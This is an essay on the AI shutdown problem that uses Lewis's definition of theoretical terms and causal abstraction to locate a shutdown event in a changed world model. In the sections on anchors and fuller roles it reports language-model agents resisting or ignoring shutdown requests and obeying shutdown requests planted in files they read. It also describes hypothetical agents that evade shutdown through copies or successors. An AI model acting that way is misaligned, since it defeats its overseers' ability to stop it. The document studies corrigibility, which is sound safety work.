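# Testing whether a learned world model contains a shutdown event, using causal abstraction

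## Why a shutdown rule needs a test for its key event

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when people press its shutdown button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem for agents that maximize expected utility, meaning agents that assign a number to every outcome and choose the action with the highest expected number. One approach is to write a shutdown rule into the utility function, so that one set of numbers applies if a certain event happens and another set applies if it does not. The event may be the pressing of the button or the agent's own powering down. The rule refers to the event as represented in the agent's model of the world, but a learning agent may replace that model, and someone must then check whether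 the new model still contains the event. One proposal is to describe the event by its causes and effects and search the new model for whatever fits the description. Causal abstraction, the theory of when one causal model is a faithful coarse description of another, offers a way to make that search mechanical.

### A utility function that switches on an event

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes an action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$, and takes a second action $a_2$. Observations in a set called Press show that someone has pressed the button. The programmers have one utility function, $U_N$, for normal operation and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses $U_N$ when $o$ is outside Press and $U_S$ when it is inside, but it can fail in two ways. If shutdown yields too little utility, the agent will sacrifice some utility to keep people away from the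 button. If shutdown yields too much, the agent will sacrifice some utility to cause a press, for example by frightening the programmers with harmful behaviour.

Utility indifference takes away the difference in pay. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator: an AI that values being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up gains nothing by seizing the detonator. In the version of Soares and colleagues, the formula is

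$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if } o\notin \text{Press}\\[2pt] U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \text{Press}\end{cases}\qquad f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid o\notin \text{Press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid o\in \text{Press};a_1].$$

Suppose that after some first action the agent expects 100 units from normal operation if nobody presses the button, and 5 units from shutting down if somebody does. Then $f$ is 95, the pressed branch is worth 5 + 95 = 100, and the agent has no reason to make a press more or less likely. Since $f$ depends only on the first action, it does not affect the choice of the second action. An agent that observes a press still picks the action with the highest expected $U_S$, which is to shut down.

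The formula has well-known faults. Soares and colleagues prove that before the observation, such an agent acts as though the button will not be pressed. It will not make even a tiny sacrifice to keep the machinery it builds responsive to shutdown commands. It also has a reason to "manage the news". If a coin toss is worth 10 units on heads and 0 on tails, the agent expects 5 units from watching the toss. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10 by the formula, because tails then never occurs among the outcomes where the button is not pressed. These faults would remain even if the agent's model of the world never changed.

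A changing model adds a different problem, because Press occurs throughout the formula, where it selects the branch and conditions both expectations in $f$. Soares and colleagues assume the set Press and, in their simplest case, a predicate that marks which final actions count as shutting down. They acknowledge that this leaves much undone. To shut down, an agent that has started to put up a building might have to stop all its heavy machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or take the structure apart, which would keep parts of the agent running for days. Armstrong likewise starts from an arbitrary event $X$ and divides the set of all possible worlds by whether $X$ came out as 1 or 0. He doubted that people could make this division themselves and thought it dangerous to leave it to an AI that "would be improving both itself and its view of the world". Thornley (2024), in *The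 shutdown problem*, proves more general theorems that also cover agents that maximize no utility function, but his framework still stipulates a state in which the button is down and the agent shuts down immediately. These assumptions are a fair starting point for theorems about incentives, but they leave open what the event is.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) give the most explicit definition of an event in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. They begin with a world model $\mu$, which consists of states, observations, actions and the probabilities that connect them. They define an event $X$ as an indicator function $I_X$ that assigns to each full history (a complete sequence of observations and actions) the probability that $X$ happened in it. If $X$ is the agent making a particular observation, this probability is 0 or 1, because the history records that observation. If $X$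 is the world being in a hidden state $s$ at step $i$, it is $\mu(s_i=s\mid h)$, the probability that the model assigns to that state given the history $h$.

This difference determines which shutdown rules still apply when the model changes. A rule about observations still applies as long as the sensors stay the same, but an agent that can alter the sensor reading can satisfy the rule without anyone having touched a button. Shutdown itself, meaning that the machinery is at rest and no subsystem is still running, is a hidden state, and its indicator has a value only relative to $\mu$. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows and uses the true $\mu$. Where its estimate differs from the truth, they say one should apply the methods within the estimate. That is sensible, but it presupposes that one can find the shutdown event in the estimate.

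A second difficulty, raised in their appendix, is that two events have the same indicator if $\mu$ does not distinguish them. Their running example is a robot that serves drinks at a concert. They treat "the robot hands over a drink" and "the guest ends up with a drink" as one event, since guests have no other source of drinks. A finer model, in which guests can also get drinks from friends, would separate the two events, but the old indicator would not determine which one the designers had meant.

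### What happens when the model changes

An agent that runs a warehouse might start with a world model that has three variables: whether someone has pressed the red button, whether the main supply to the agent is cut, and whether the agent is active. Its designers define the shutdown event as "the main supply is cut". After a year of further learning, the agent has a new model that predicts the warehouse better. This model contains voltages on forty lines, the charge of several batteries, and a schedule of computing jobs spread over a dozen machines. No variable in it is named "main supply" or takes the values "cut" and "not cut", so the shutdown rule refers to a variable that no longer exists.

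Such a change in the variables an agent's model uses to describe the world is called an ontological shift. Peter de Blanc, who studied its effect on an agent's goals, called the resulting problem an ontological crisis. What the warehouse agent does next depends on details that nobody may have considered. If its software evaluates a missing variable as "false", the agent treats every history as one without a shutdown and maximizes $U_N$ even when the button is down. If the software instead gives the event probability zero, the correction term becomes undefined, because it contains an expectation conditional on that event. Armstrong foresaw this kind of singularity, zero divided by zero, for an AI that works out beforehand that one outcome is impossible. The worst failure could be that of a rule that pointed to "the second entry of the state vector", because nothing crashes when the rule now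 points to whatever the new model stores there, perhaps the voltage on one line.

Whether the designers can repair the rule depends on what happened to the old event. In a reductive shift, something in the new model still realizes the old concept, although the model describes it in other terms, while in an eliminative shift nothing does. Steven Savitt drew this distinction in 1974, in the dispute within philosophy of mind over whether beliefs and desires exist, and called the two kinds of theory change "ontologically conservative" and "ontologically radical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives light as an example of the conservative kind. Physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and gave up much of what people had believed about it, but they never concluded that light did not exist.

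Temperature has a similar history and is closer to the warehouse case. The basic variables in the kinetic theory of gases are the positions and velocities of molecules, not temperature. Yet the average kinetic energy of the molecules behaves as temperature was supposed to, rising when the gas is heated and determining its pressure at a given volume. A single variable in the old theory turned out to be a function of a great many variables in the new one. Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies release, has no such counterpart. The chemistry of oxygen contains nothing that burning bodies release and that also fills phlogiston's other roles, so chemists dropped the word.

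In the warehouse, the shift is reductive if some joint condition of the forty lines and the batteries amounts to the supply being cut. It is eliminative if the agent now runs on machines that share no supply, so that no condition of the hardware stops the whole agent. Someone who mistakes a reductive shift for an eliminative one will discard a working safeguard, while the opposite mistake ties the safeguard to whatever event most resembles the one that is gone.

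Designers of a shutdown rule need a criterion, which they can state before the shift and apply after it, for whether the new world model explains the shutdown event or eliminates it. Philosophers have not always found this distinction easy to draw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine asked whether physicalism repudiates mental states or merely explains what they are, and he took comfort in the thought that the distinction is unreal. Designers can't accept that answer for a shutdown rule, because the agent either has an event to act on or has none.

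### The Ramsey–Lewis method

David Lewis supplied such a criterion, building on an idea of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) he asked how a new scientific theory can give meaning to the new words that it introduces. Call those words T-terms, and call every word that people understood before the theory an O-term. The "O" stands for "old" or "original"; an O-term need not report an observation. Lewis's recipe has three steps:

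1. Write the theory as one long sentence, its postulate, $T[t]$, in which the T-term $t$ occurs.
2. Replace $t$ throughout by a variable $x$. Whatever makes the resulting formula $T[x]$ true realizes the theory.
3. Define $t$ as the one thing that realizes the theory: $t = \iota x\,T[x]$, which reads "the $x$ such that $T[x]$".

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates this with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, then describes what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names, but the story defines them by specifying three roles. When the listeners learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. On Lewis's account, this identification follows deductively from the definition and the facts, without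 an extra assumption to link the two vocabularies.

A very small theory of shutdown might have two clauses: pressing the button causes shutdown, and shutdown causes the agent's activity to stop. "Shutdown" is the T-term. "Button", "activity" and "causes" are O-terms. Putting a variable for the T-term and prefixing "there is" gives the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

$$\exists x\,\big(\text{pressing the button causes } x\ \wedge\ x \text{ causes the agent's activity to stop}\big).$$

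The sentence no longer contains the word "shutdown" or mentions a main supply. We can therefore test it against the new world model as easily as against the old one, provided the new model still represents the button and the agent's activity. An example in Lewis's 1970 paper is close to the warehouse case. A first theory describes a machine in terms of unnamed inner states, with laws specifying how a given input in a given state produces an output and moves the machine into another state. Engineers later obtain a complete account of the mechanism. If the first theory was right, they can find conditions of the moving parts, currents and voltages that follow exactly those laws, and because their account is complete, they can also show that no other conditions do. The states in the first theory are therefore those mechanical conditions.

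Lewis holds that if nothing realizes the theory, its terms name nothing, and his example is phlogiston. This is an eliminative shift. He says the same of a theory with several realizations. Rudolf Carnap, whose treatment Lewis was revising, would have let the terms name the parts of some unspecified realization. Lewis objected that any choice among the realizations would be arbitrary. An arbitrary choice could be dangerous in a shutdown rule, because two realizations that agree today may disagree later.

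The two-clause theory has this defect. Pressing the button sends a signal down a wire, the signal opens a relay, and the open relay lets a voltage drop. Each of these is an effect of the press and a cause of the stop, so each realizes the theory, and by Lewis's standard "shutdown" names none of them. The remedy is to add clauses. For example, the clause that shutdown also follows when a technician pulls the plug excludes the signal in the wire. But Lewis noted that a stronger theory, while less likely to have multiple realizations, is more likely to have none.

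Lewis also left room for error in the theory. Suppose the detective said that Y climbed to the attic at 11:17, but should have said 11:37. The story is then strictly true of nobody, but it is very nearly true of three particular people. Lewis lets the names refer to them, provided that this near-realization is nearer than any other and near enough. He admitted that near-realization is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand", and he did not analyze it. An engineer who wants a machine to run the test has to supply that analysis.

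When scientists revise a theory, its terms could take their meaning from the first version or the latest. Lewis thought that either view could be defended, but that each had drawbacks. For a shutdown rule, the first version seems the better choice. If "shutdown" meant whatever the agent's current theory made it mean, each round of learning could change the meaning slightly without anyone having decided on the result.

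This approach works only if the O-terms keep their meaning. Lewis counted only realizations under a fixed interpretation of the old vocabulary. Without one, a description by role would fit almost anything, an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised against a purely structural account of knowledge. In the warehouse, somebody must therefore locate the button and the agent's activity, called the anchor variables, in the new model before the search for shutdown begins.

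### Causes as equations

The weakest word in the two-clause theory is "causes". Lewis took it as an old term that everyone understands, which is reasonable between people but gives a program nothing to compute. Structural causal models (SCMs) supply a definition that a program can check. In the form that Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use, an SCM has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. The first warehouse model can serve as an example. Let $B=1$ mean that someone has pressed the button, $C=1$ that the supply is cut, and $A=1$ that the agent is active:

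$$B=U_B,\qquad C=\max(B,\,U_C),\qquad A=U_A\,(1-C).$$

The exogenous variables are $U_B$ (whether a staff member decides to press), $U_C$ (whether a fault cuts the supply) and $U_A$ (whether there is work to do). The supply is cut if someone presses or a fault occurs, and the agent is active if there is work and the supply is intact.

A context is one setting of the exogenous variables. This model has eight contexts, and because the equations contain no loops, each context fixes the value of every variable. On a day when nobody decides to press, there is no fault, and there is work, the solution is $B=0$, $C=0$, $A=1$. Assigning a probability to each context makes the model probabilistic.

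An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values and leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged. Cutting the supply by hand, written $C\leftarrow 1$, replaces the equation for $C$ with $C=1$. In the context just described, the result is $B=0$, $C=1$, $A=0$. The agent stops, but the button stays up because the equation for $B$ does not include $C$. Beckers and Halpern also give each model a set of allowed interventions, those that matter for the purpose at hand, such as the ones people can carry out.

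Setting a value is different from observing it, because only an observation is evidence about what came before. Suppose that staff press the button on one day in ten, faults occur independently on one day in ten, and either one cuts the supply. The supply is then cut on 19 days in 100, and on 10 of those 19 someone has pressed the button. Anyone who observes a cut should therefore put the probability of a press at about 53 per cent. If an engineer instead cuts the supply by hand every morning, the probability of a press stays at 10 per cent, because the intervention changes only what comes after it.

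This matters for the search because many things accompany a shutdown without playing its role. Suppose we add a status lamp to the model, with the equation $L=C$. As long as nobody intervenes, the lamp and the cut agree in all eight contexts, so we could not distinguish them from any amount of recorded data. We can distinguish them with a single intervention. If we switch the lamp on by hand while there is work and the supply is intact, the agent carries on. "Shutdown causes the activity to stop" is a claim about what happens when we set the variable, and the lamp does not satisfy it.

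### From a role to a map

Writing causes as equations lets the designers put the theory of shutdown in the same form as the learned model they want to search. They write a small SCM by hand, called the role model, which specifies the causes and effects of shutdown. The world model is the agent's learned model of its environment, treated as a much larger SCM. With the Ramsey sentence, the designers were looking for an $x$ that stands in the right relations to the button and to the activity. Now they are looking for a function, the state map $\tau$, that translates each state of the world model into a state of the role model. They fix $\tau$ in advance on the anchor variables, so that the world model's description of the red button maps to "button" and its description of the agent's running jobs maps to "activity". They leave open the part of $\tau$ that gives a value for "shutdown". That value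 may depend on one variable of the world model or on all forty voltages together, much as temperature depends on all the molecules of a gas.

The map $\tau$ has to respect interventions, since one can always write down some rule that labels states "shutdown" and "no shutdown". This requires a second function, the intervention map $\omega$, which translates interventions on the world model into interventions on the role model. Beckers and Halpern explain the basic requirement, which Paul Rubenstein and colleagues had formulated in 2017, by comparing two procedures. In the first, a tester intervenes in the world model, say by opening a group of relays, runs the equations, and translates the outcome with $\tau$. In the second, the tester translates the intervention with $\omega$, here into "set shutdown to 1", and then runs the role model's equations. For every allowed intervention, both procedures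 must give the same probabilities for the role model's variables. The claim that something plays the shutdown role then becomes the claim that some map from the world model to the role model meets this requirement.

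## Writing the shutdown role as a small causal model

The two-clause theory of shutdown, by which pressing the button causes shutdown and shutdown stops the agent's activity, fits into a role model with three variables. Let $B=1$ mean that someone has pressed the button, $S=1$ that the agent has shut down, and $A=1$ that the agent is active. The equations are

$$B=U,\qquad S=B,\qquad A=1-S,$$

where the exogenous variable $U$ is 1 if somebody decides to press. The model has only two contexts. If nobody decides to press, the agent stays active; if somebody does, it shuts down and becomes inactive.

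When the system is only observed, $S$ always equals $B$ and is always the opposite of $A$, so shutdown cannot be told apart from the button press or from inactivity. Only interventions can distinguish the three. Each cell below gives the values of $B$, $S$ and $A$, in that order.

| Intervention | Nobody decides to press ($U=0$) | Somebody decides to press ($U=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
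| $B\leftarrow 1$ | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| $S\leftarrow 1$ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| $S\leftarrow 0$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| $A\leftarrow 0$ | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| $A\leftarrow 1$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The equation $B=U$ means that nothing further down the chain can press the button. If an engineer shuts the agent down by hand while nobody wants to press the button, the agent stops but the button stays up, so shutdown is distinct from the button press. The equation $S=B$ means that pressing the button causes shutdown, whatever caused the press. Halting the agent's activity in some other way does not cause shutdown. For example, holding the agent idle gives the values 0, 0, 0, so shutdown is also distinct from inactivity.

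The equation $A=1-S$ is stronger than the verbal clause behind it. Because $B$ does not appear in the equation, a press can affect the agent's activity only through shutdown, which the verbal theory left open. If somebody presses the button while an engineer blocks the shutdown, the result is $B=1$, $S=0$, $A=1$, and the agent stays active. But suppose a press also rings a bell, and a guard who hears it locks up the agent's forklifts. Blocking the shutdown would then not keep the agent active, so the role model would not fit that warehouse.

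### Where to put the anchors

The three equations also fit systems that have no buttons or agents. For example, every row of the table still holds if $B$ is a light switch, $S$ is the lamp's circuit and $A$ is the darkness in the room. Only the anchor variables, which serve the same function as Lewis's old terms, connect the role model to the warehouse.

The designers also have to decide which event $B$ represents. A person wants the agent to stop, reaches for the button and presses it, a signal travels, and the agent registers an observation. Soares and colleagues model the press as a set of observations, which is the last step in this chain. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) treats the button as a specific modelling assumption and replaces it with a shutdown request, which need not be a button press.

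Requests in words make awkward anchors, because if $B$ is "text asking the agent to stop has appeared", requests planted in the agent's reading material count as presses. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded work session of a language-model agent and scores the reply. In the main runs, the agent can check a signature that identifies the trusted operator, and a reply of TERMINATE counts as stopping. Another version has no signatures and plants a shutdown request inside files and query results that the agent reads during its task, where the right response is to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such runs and Grok 4.6 in 15. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped, but it also failed to comply with 47.5 per cent of the genuine unsigned requests on the same set of command-line tasks.

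Even when a shutdown request is genuine, it can be unclear which event it refers to. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved mathematics problems by running a script and learned partway through that the next call would shut them down. Some found ways to keep answering questions, and Grok 4 often did so despite an instruction to allow shutdown. When DeepMind researchers told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by calling the script again, the resistance disappeared.

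A similar mistake is possible with the other anchor, $A$, which should track whether the agent's jobs are still running rather than what the agent announces about stopping. In the main benchmark runs of Biyani and colleagues, most of the agents that failed to comply issued further task commands without declaring a refusal. Explicit refusals or postponements made up 17 per cent of the failures on one benchmark and 29 per cent on the other, so a variable that recorded only announcements would have missed the rest. The TERMINATE reply is also an announcement, so it suits a test of compliance but not the measurement of $A$.

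### Two proposals that intervene on the button

Two proposed solutions to the shutdown problem use counterfactuals on a causal model, but they place the intervention at different points in the chain from the wish for shutdown to the shutdown signal.

In the forum post *Stop button*, the agent evaluates each plan in two counterfactual futures. In one, a human tries to press the button, and the plan scores well if the button goes down and the AI stops. In the other, no human tries, and the plan is scored by the ordinary utility function. Because each future fixes whether a human tries, a plan can't raise its score by frightening or soothing people. A plan that breaks the button scores worse in the first future, because the attempt fails.

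Wentworth and Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, intervene on the button itself. Their agent has two subagents and takes a default action whenever they disagree. A work subagent maximizes the ordinary utility function under do(button = unpressed), and a shutdown subagent maximizes a shutdown utility function under do(button = pressed). Each plans as if the button were certain to be in the state it assumes, so each will agree to hand over control if the button turns out to be in the other state. Until then, the shutdown subagent can veto plans that would make a later shutdown worse, such as building a successor that pursues only the ordinary goal.

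In the notation of the role model, *Stop button* sets $U$, and Wentworth and Lorell set $B$. When the agent sets $U$, the mechanism linking a person's decision to the button stays in the calculation, and damaging it lowers the agent's utility. Setting $B$ bypasses that mechanism. A reply in the comments confirms that the shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button.

The extra protection makes the anchor harder to find. The world model must be modular enough to contain a variable for "human wants to press the button", which is a mental state. *Stop button* suggests learning one model of physics and another of people's behaviour, joining them only at people's bodies, and swapping the behaviour model to produce the counterfactual. The swapped-in people would have to press the button much as real people do, or the agent would learn to respond only to odd behaviour. A switch is easier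 to find, but Wentworth and Lorell do not claim to have found it. They list as open problems how both subagents come to mean the same thing by "pressed", how that meaning comes to match the operator's, and how it stays stable as the subagents learn more. Both proposals therefore depend on already having the anchor, and neither would work after an ontological shift unless someone found the anchor again.

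### When an anchor shifts too

An ontological shift can also change how the anchors are represented. The warehouse agent's new model may represent the red button as a force on a plate and a gap between two contacts, and the agent's own activity as entries in a job schedule. One could treat "button" and "activity" as roles too and search for whatever fills them, but describing those roles would require other fixed terms.

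Lewis's method allows several terms to be defined jointly, as the detective's story defines X, Y and Z. The designers could look for three variables together, described in terms that survived the shift: staff touch the first when they want the agent to stop, and the third moves goods around the building. With fewer fixed terms, more trios fit. Lewis also points out that jointly defined terms either all refer or all fail to refer, so a bad enough error about the button could leave "activity" without a referent too. He considers a circular pair of definitions in which colours are whatever causes certain sensations, and the sensations are whatever those colours cause. He holds that both definitions can be correct, although nobody could discover both meanings from the circle alone. A search program with no fixed terms would have the same problem.

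The alternative is to define $B$ and $A$ by hardware, with $B$ as the voltage on the input pin wired to the button and $A$ as the commands that reach the motors. These channels stay fixed when the world model changes, since the model has to predict the pin's input and the effects of the motor commands. But an agent can tamper with the pin, and idle motors are weak evidence of shutdown if the agent has delegated its work to others. The definitions also fail if the hardware is replaced. It seems better to use the channels as evidence for locating $B$ and $A$ than as their definition. A model that predicts the pin's voltage must represent whatever normally changes it, including the button.

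### Clauses for a fuller role

The three equations leave out much of what people expect of a shutdown. Soares and colleagues add a requirement about successors to those that define the shutdown problem. The utility function should favour building successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. Most of the requirements concern the agent's motives. Only two describe the event itself, namely that shutdown follows a button press and that it extends to successors. These two supply clauses for the shutdown role.

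*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalizes the shutdown problem using an SCM in which some variables are decisions, which have no equation until someone specifies the agent's policy. By its definition, a shutdown problem contains a path $D_1\to H\to D_2\to S\to U$. A 0 in this model corresponds to a 1 in the role model, and $U$ here is a human's utility, unrelated to the exogenous $U$ above.

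| Role model | Carey and Everitt |
|---|---|
| no counterpart | $D_1$: the agent's earlier decision, which may influence the human or create subagents |
| $B=1$: someone has pressed the button | $H=0$: the human requests shutdown |
| no counterpart | $D_2$: the agent's decision whether to obey |
| $S=1$: the agent has shut down | $S=0$: the system and any subagents have shut down |
| $A=0$: the agent is inactive | no counterpart |
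| no counterpart | $U$: how good the outcome is for the human |

Their model has no variable for activity. $S$ is defined only by its verbal description, which is enough for comparing policies but gives a search program nothing to look for. However, they separate what shutdown is from whether the agent obeys, which the equation $S=B$ conflates. They define obedience as the condition $P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$, which a policy can violate. In their running example, a chatbot responds to a shutdown request by opening a new window and continuing the conversation.

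This matters for the clause that a press causes shutdown. Suppose that an agent ignores the button and its world model correctly predicts this. No variable in the model then satisfies $S=B$, so the search would find nothing that plays the shutdown role, even though staff could still stop the machines by other means. Biyani and colleagues found such disobedience in recorded developer sessions, where agents did not comply with 1.4 per cent of signed requests. In 60.8 per cent of those cases, the agent had already received confirmation that the signature was valid. Carey and Everitt avoid the problem by making the decision to obey a separate variable. They can then also represent an agent that decides to obey but has created subagents it cannot stop, and a human command that takes effect whatever the agent decides. In the role model this would mean writing $S=BD$, with $D=1$ if the agent complies,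 which adds another variable to anchor. A simpler remedy is to give shutdown a second cause, a technician pulling the plug ($P=1$), so that the role does not depend on the button alone.

The next clause concerns inactivity from other causes. The equation $A=1-S$ implies that the agent works whenever it has not shut down, which is false if the agent ever runs out of orders. We can correct this by adding a variable $W$, which is 1 when there is work and 0 otherwise, so that $A=W(1-S)$. An agent with no orders can now be idle without having shut down. Placing an order is an intervention that distinguishes the two states, because it makes an idle agent start working but not one that has shut down.

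Shutdown must also stop successors and copies. Once an agent can build other agents, Soares and colleagues no longer define shutdown by the agent's final action alone, because whether everything stops also depends on what it built earlier. Let $K=1$ mean that a successor exists and has work, let $A'$ be the successor's activity, and add the equation $A'=K(1-S)$. An event that halts only the original machine doesn't fill the shutdown role, because when $K=1$, setting that event to 1 leaves $A'$ at 1.

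*Stop button* shows what happens without this clause. Its shutdown condition is that the button goes down and the AI stops, perhaps within a minute. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI stops but its drones go on to kill everyone, and the plan still gets a high score in both counterfactual versions. A commenter describes a more direct route, in which the agent builds a copy with no connection to the button, presses the button, and lets the copy pursue the original goal.

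With these additions the role model becomes

$$S=\max(B,P),\qquad A=W(1-S),\qquad A'=K(1-S),$$

where exogenous variables determine $B$, $P$, $W$ and $K$.

The model could also describe how a shutdown should proceed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an OFF action that leads to a null state with zero reward, which the system never leaves. This is convenient for proving a theorem, but it excludes any shutdown after which the operators switch the agent on again. Carey and Everitt say that the agent should ideally cease its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user, because a sudden switch-off could be dangerous if the agent runs an electricity network. But the agent must act to return control, so a clause that requires this conflicts with one that requires all activity to stop at once. Designers who want both must add time to the model,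 with a period for the handover followed by a deadline for stopping all activity.

### How many clauses to require

Each clause rules out some false candidates, as the plug clause rules out the signal in the wire, but a clause can also contain a false belief. Suppose the designers had added that shutdown opens the main supply's breaker, which was true in the old warehouse. The agent now runs on machines in several buildings, and a halt order that all of them obey would stop it and its successors. The halt order opens no breaker, so nothing counts as shutdown once the role includes the breaker clause.

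The risk grows quickly with the number of clauses. If a role has ten clauses and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of staying true through a shift, the chance that all ten stay true is only about 60 per cent, while the chance that at least eight do is about 99 per cent. Real clauses are unlikely to be independent, since one hardware change can make several false at once, but the gain from tolerating a few failures can still be large.

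Lewis proposes this kind of tolerance for the everyday truisms that define words such as "pain". He forms "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them" rather than joining them all with "and", so it does not matter if a few are wrong. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* contains the general idea, which is to define the terms by a slightly weaker theory whose exact realizations are the near-realizations of the original.

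For shutdown, the weaker theory can be a family of role models. The model above has four clauses: a press causes shutdown, pulling the plug causes shutdown, shutdown stops the agent, and shutdown stops its successors. If any three are enough, the family has four members, each leaving out a different clause. Leaving out a clause takes some care, because every endogenous variable in an SCM needs an equation. To drop the plug clause, the designers remove $P$, reduce the equation for $S$ to $S=B$, and test only cases in which no one pulls the plug. To drop the successor clause, they remove $A'$ and $K$. A candidate realizer passes if it fits at least one member of the family.

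The definition should not treat all clauses alike, since one member of this family accepts an event that leaves successors running. Lewis's account allows some truisms to enter the definition as fixed conjuncts, so important that nothing that violates them counts even as a near-realization, while the rest belong to the cluster. For shutdown, the two clauses about what it stops should be fixed, and the two about what causes it can be optional, as long as at least one holds. The agent that ignores its button then no longer makes the search fail, because the member without the press clause still fits the event that follows when a technician pulls the plug.

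More than one event can also fit a family. Suppose a press issues a halt order, pulling the plug cuts the supply, and either one stops the agent and all its successors. "The halt order is in force" fits the member without the plug clause, and "the supply is cut" fits the member without the press clause. The condition that at least one holds fits the model with all four clauses. Lewis gives the name to the nearest realization, so "shutdown" refers to this condition, even though the world model may have no single variable for it.

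## Choosing a standard of match between two causal models

Testing whether an event fits a role model requires a definition of fit. Theorists of causal abstraction have proposed several increasingly strict conditions, most of them in response to a counterexample. A loose condition may accept an event that does not stop the agent, while a strict one may reject a real shutdown event because the world model stores it in an awkward form.

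### Exact transformations

The loosest condition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Write $P_L^{\,i}$ for the distribution over states of the world model (the low-level model) after an intervention $i$, and $P_H^{\,j}$ for the distribution over states of the role model (the high-level model) after an intervention $j$. The role model is an exact transformation of the world model if

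$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big)=P_H^{\,\omega(i)}\qquad\text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

The left side gives the result of intervening first and translating second, and the right side the reverse.

Many groupings of variables fail this condition. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, which doctors once thought affected the risk of heart disease. In some trials, diets that raised the total reduced heart disease, while other trials found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk according to the current consensus, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose a patient has 120 units of LDL and 50 of HDL. A diet that adds 30 units of LDL and a diet that adds 30 units of HDL both bring the total to 200, so both translate into "set total cholesterol to 200". The first diet raises the risk and the second lowers it, so no high-level model can match both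 effects with that one intervention.

The same mistake is possible in the warehouse example. If ten of the forty lines feed the agent's computers and thirty feed the lights, cutting ten lines could stop the agent or only turn off lights, depending on which ten are cut. "Ten lines are dead" therefore cannot be a value of the shutdown variable, although "all ten computer lines are dead" might be. Aggregates work better when their parts have the same influence. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in linear models, one can replace a set of causes and a set of effects with their respective averages if every cause has the same total influence on the effects. Their proof covers only interventions that set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both.

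The definition places two more requirements on the intervention map $\omega$. It must be surjective, meaning that every allowed intervention on the role model is the translation of at least one on the world model, so "set shutdown to 1" always stands for something that someone could do in the warehouse. It must also preserve order. One intervention precedes another if the second sets everything the first sets, to the same values, and possibly others. Cutting line 1 precedes cutting lines 1 and 2, and doing nothing precedes every intervention. If one intervention precedes another in the world model, its translation must precede the other's translation in the role model.

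An example from Rubenstein and colleagues shows what goes wrong without this requirement. The low-level model has the equations

$$X_1=E_1,\qquad X_2=-E_1,\qquad X_3=X_1+X_2+E_3,$$

and the high-level model keeps only the sum $Y_1$ of the first two variables and the outcome $Y_2$. Its equations are $Y_1=F_1$ and $Y_2=Y_1+F_2$, where $F_1$ has the same distribution as $E_1$ and $F_2$ the same as $E_3$. As long as nobody intervenes, $X_1$ and $X_2$ cancel and their sum is always 0. If someone sets $X_2$ to 0, the sum varies as $E_1$ does. All the distributions therefore agree if $\omega$ translates "do nothing" as "set $Y_1$ to 0", and "set $X_2$ to 0" as "do nothing". But this translation describes an untouched system as a manipulated one. In a shutdown test, it could describe an ordinary working day as a day on which somebody had forced a shutdown.

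Requiring that doing nothing translates into doing nothing is not enough. In a variant of the example, $X_1$ is always 1, setting $X_2$ to 0 translates into setting $Y_1$ to 1, and setting both variables to 0 translates into setting $Y_1$ to 0. The second low-level intervention adds to the first, but their high-level translations contradict each other. Preserving order excludes both translations.

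Exact transformations also compose. If the role model is an exact transformation of the agent's old world model, and the old world model is an exact transformation of the new one, then the role model is an exact transformation of the new world model. So designers could follow a shutdown event through several reductive shifts by checking each step, provided that the allowed interventions match from one step to the next.

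### Matches that depend on the probabilities

An exact transformation compares distributions, so anything with probability zero doesn't affect the result. In an extreme example from Beckers and Halpern, the only intervention allowed in either of two models is doing nothing, and a single context in each model has probability 1. If $\tau$ maps every state of one model to the only state that occurs in the other, the condition holds for any two models, even if they describe unrelated systems such as a toaster and a shutdown button.

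Their remedy is to require the match for every distribution. The role model is a *uniform transformation* of the world model if, whatever distribution one puts on the contexts of the world model, some distribution on the contexts of the role model makes it an exact transformation. They prove that, when the allowed interventions are countable, this is equivalent to a condition without any probabilities. There must be a function $\tau_U$ from contexts of the world model to contexts of the role model such that

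$$\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big)=M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big)\qquad\text{for every context } u \text{ and allowed intervention } i,$$

where $M(u,i)$ is the state that the model reaches in context $u$ after intervention $i$. The two routes must now agree one context at a time.

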